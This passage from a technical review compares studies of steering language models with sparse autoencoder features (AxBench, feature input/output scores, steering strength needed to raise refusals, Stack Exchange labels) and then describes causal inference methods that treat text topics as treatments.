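The perplexities come from the unsteered model and are meant to measure fluency, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that steering preserved it. That is reasonable up to a strength of about 30, where the averages for the eight datasets were between 7.5 and 8.9, compared with about 6.2 for unsteered text. At 50, the strength that won most often, they were between 11 and 20. Part of the increase may come from the unusual subjects, because even well-written text about a randomly chosen topic is less predictable. But some texts at 50 contain plain errors, such as "and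 it'ens with blossoms" in a description of a tree.

The remaining experiment used no judge or label. For each topic, Zheng and colleagues took up to ten documents with a large share of it and an equal number with a large share of some other topic, then measured how steering changed the probability the language model gave each group. Deleting the topic made its own documents less probable relative to the others, and adding it at higher strengths made them more probable. Steering vectors built from only the top one, five or ten features had a smaller effect than the full vector.

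This is better evidence than the win rates, because a direction that merely disrupted the model would not favour one group of documents over another. The two tests sometimes give different results. For the version based on BERTopic, steered texts won between 85% and 99% of the comparisons, but steering did not always raise the relative probability of a topic's own documents.

### Thematic components or steerable directions

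*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It calls the features of a sparse autoencoder "thematic components rather than steerable directions" and suggests that single features may be poorly suited to controlling a model.

Girrbach and Akata ran no steering experiment. They based their conclusion on a derivation of the autoencoder's training objective, which does not cover what a network's later layers do with an altered activation. The embeddings in their experiments were final outputs, with no later layers generating text, so there was no text generation to steer.

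Their more cautious claim, that a theme is a combination of features, fits the result that the full steering vector worked better than one or a few features. The disagreement is about single features, which other researchers have tested directly.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests detection and steering on the same concepts. The concepts, 500 for each of two layers in two sizes of the Gemma-2 model, come from published descriptions of autoencoder features. In the detection test, a method must score texts that contain the concept higher than texts that don't. In the steering test, the model answers an unrelated instruction while the method pushes it towards the concept.

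A language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and any zero makes the whole score zero. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
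| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept in labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A simple request in the prompt steered the text more than five times as well as an autoencoder feature. The last three rows matter more for the meaning of a label. Choosing features with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly and steered worst of all the methods in the table, so a direction that recognises a concept very well may be nearly useless for producing it.

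Wu and colleagues blamed part of the result on the descriptions, which a program had written and which often referred to particular words and missed more abstract ideas. A feature with a wrong description fails the test even if it steers the text perfectly towards something else.

### Features that detect and features that drive

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered a different explanation for AxBench's results. They argued that some features mainly respond to the input while others mainly affect the output, and that people had been choosing features by what activates them. They scored each feature on both roles. Both scores start from the 20 words that the feature's direction favours most when it is converted directly into scores for the vocabulary.

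- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear among those 20 words.
- The output score is the rise in the probability of the best-placed of those words, adjusted for its rank, when one turns the feature up sharply after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

One feature in an early layer of Gemma-2 2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It responded to the word "primary", but steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on texts beginning "She saw a". At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

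Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third high output scores. Few had both. One that did responded to "contact" but made the model produce "lenses". The label "contact", chosen from the texts that activate the feature, would therefore not describe its effect on the output.

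They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Steering score, Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features that passed the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
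| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues described this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they were comparing their filtered features with the original figures. When they repeated the experiment, the features scored much higher even without the filter, perhaps because they had to draw new instructions. The filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts.

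*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions are similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, possibly because autoencoders often split one concept among several features.

### How hard one has to push

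In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest steering strength that made a model refuse requests noticeably more often. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and had at least a small effect on the output. They then tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest at which the share of refusals rose by ten percentage points.

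In one layer of Gemma-2 2B, 12 of 100 features never reached that threshold. In a deep layer of Gemma-2 9B, 46 of 100 never did. All of these features had passed the check for an effect on the output, so a feature can influence the next word and still be too weak to steer a whole behaviour. A steering experiment may also fail only because the steering was not strong enough. But stronger steering can garble the text, and about a quarter of the outputs at layer 20 were too garbled to score.

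The autoencoder's weights partly predicted how hard each feature had to be pushed. Features whose directions lay close to many others needed a weaker push, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 between crowding and the strength required. Khan and colleagues explain that pushing one feature in a crowded region also pushes its neighbours. Lim and colleagues had found that crowded features reappeared most often when they retrained an autoencoder. A push that moves several features at once is poor evidence for the label of any one of them, so the two findings together don't show that crowded features are better. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 features tested raised refusals by ten points at some strength, and it seems unlikely that each of them stands for refusal.

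### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same autoencoders with different labels. They took posts from 11 forums of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They selected the 50 best pairs that also passed a minimum output score, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

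With these labels, features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting remained better. On the part of the score that measures only whether the text contains the concept, the features scored nearly as high as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that dropping the output score made only a modest difference. Features they had chosen only because they responded to baseball posts also made the model write about baseball.

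This conflicts with the view that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. The kind of label may explain the difference. A feature that detects the word "primary" is unlikely to promote "primary" again, because the next word is more likely to be "school". Texts about baseball usually stay on baseball, so a feature that recognises the theme can also help to predict what comes next. If this is right, detection and steering should agree best for themes and worst for the word-level descriptions in AxBench. None of these studies compared the two kinds of label directly.

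Jørgensen and Hansen see successful steering as confirmation of a feature's true label, since steering is a causal experiment. But they also call it "controlled *damage*" to the model, which is in tension with that view. If forcing a feature to many times its usual value turns a text to baseball, the feature's direction can produce that theme. Showing that the model uses the feature to produce the theme in ordinary text would require changes within the normal range, such as the deletion test that Zheng and colleagues ran on whole topics.

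The main results are therefore compatible, because the studies ask for different things:

| Study | What it changes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A weighted sum of many features | One steered text matches the topic better than any unsteered text |
| Wu and colleagues | One feature with an automatic description | The answer contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent |
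| Arad and colleagues, main test | One feature | The text contains the words its direction favours |
| Khan and colleagues | One feature active on safety-related prompts | Refusals rise by ten points |

Text steered with a topic can fit the topic's label better than unsteered text nine times out of ten and still fit it much worse than text produced by a prompt. The comparison with prompting matters to someone who wants to control a model, but it is irrelevant to whether the label is true, because asking a model to write about baseball gives no information about any particular feature.

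### Topics as treatments

Social scientists treat topics as causes in another sense, asking how a text's topics affect its readers. In 2016, Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer proposed a method for finding treatments, the features whose effects are measured, in a collection of texts and estimating their effects. In an experiment with biographies of political candidates, voters favoured candidates with military service and rated lawyers lower.

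Fong and Grimmer's model gives each text a list of hidden variables z, each of which is 1 if a topic is present and 0 if it is absent. Unlike topic proportions, these can all be 1 at once. The topics have to explain both the words and the readers' responses:

response = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + noise

where b₁ is the effect of the first topic, and so on. Naoki Egami, Fong, Grimmer and colleagues set out the procedure in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018):

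1. Assign texts to readers at random and record their responses.
2. Use one part of the data, the training set, to discover topics that are related to the responses.
3. Find out which of these topics occur in the texts of the other part, the test set, without looking at the responses to those texts.
4. Estimate the effects in the test set, for example with a linear regression of the responses on the topics.

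The third step prevents a circular result. Suppose the model has learned that readers give texts about sport 60 points on average and other texts 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Based on its words alone, one text has a 50% probability of being about sport. If the model may also use the reader's score, a score of 60 raises that probability to 62%, and a score of 50 lowers it to 38%. High scores then make texts more likely to count as being about sport, so a regression would find that sport raises scores even if it had no effect.

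Splitting the data solves a related problem. If researchers look through many topics and keep those associated with high scores, some of the associations will be due to chance, and these should disappear in new texts with new readers.

Random assignment makes the readers of one text similar to the readers of another, but the texts may still differ in ways other than the topic. If biographies that mention military service also tend to be about older candidates, an effect of age may look like an effect of service. Researchers have to measure the other features that affect readers' responses or assume that those features are unrelated to the topic.

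"Adding a topic" is also ambiguous, because it requires choosing particular words. In the toy collection, one can make "goal match vote" more about sport by adding either "goal" or "match". LDA gives both of the longer documents the same topic shares, but readers may react to them differently. The estimated effect is then an average over the ways the collection's texts expressed the topic, and it may not hold for a new text that expresses it in another way. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) narrows the treatment to groups of similar phrases, which limits such differences.
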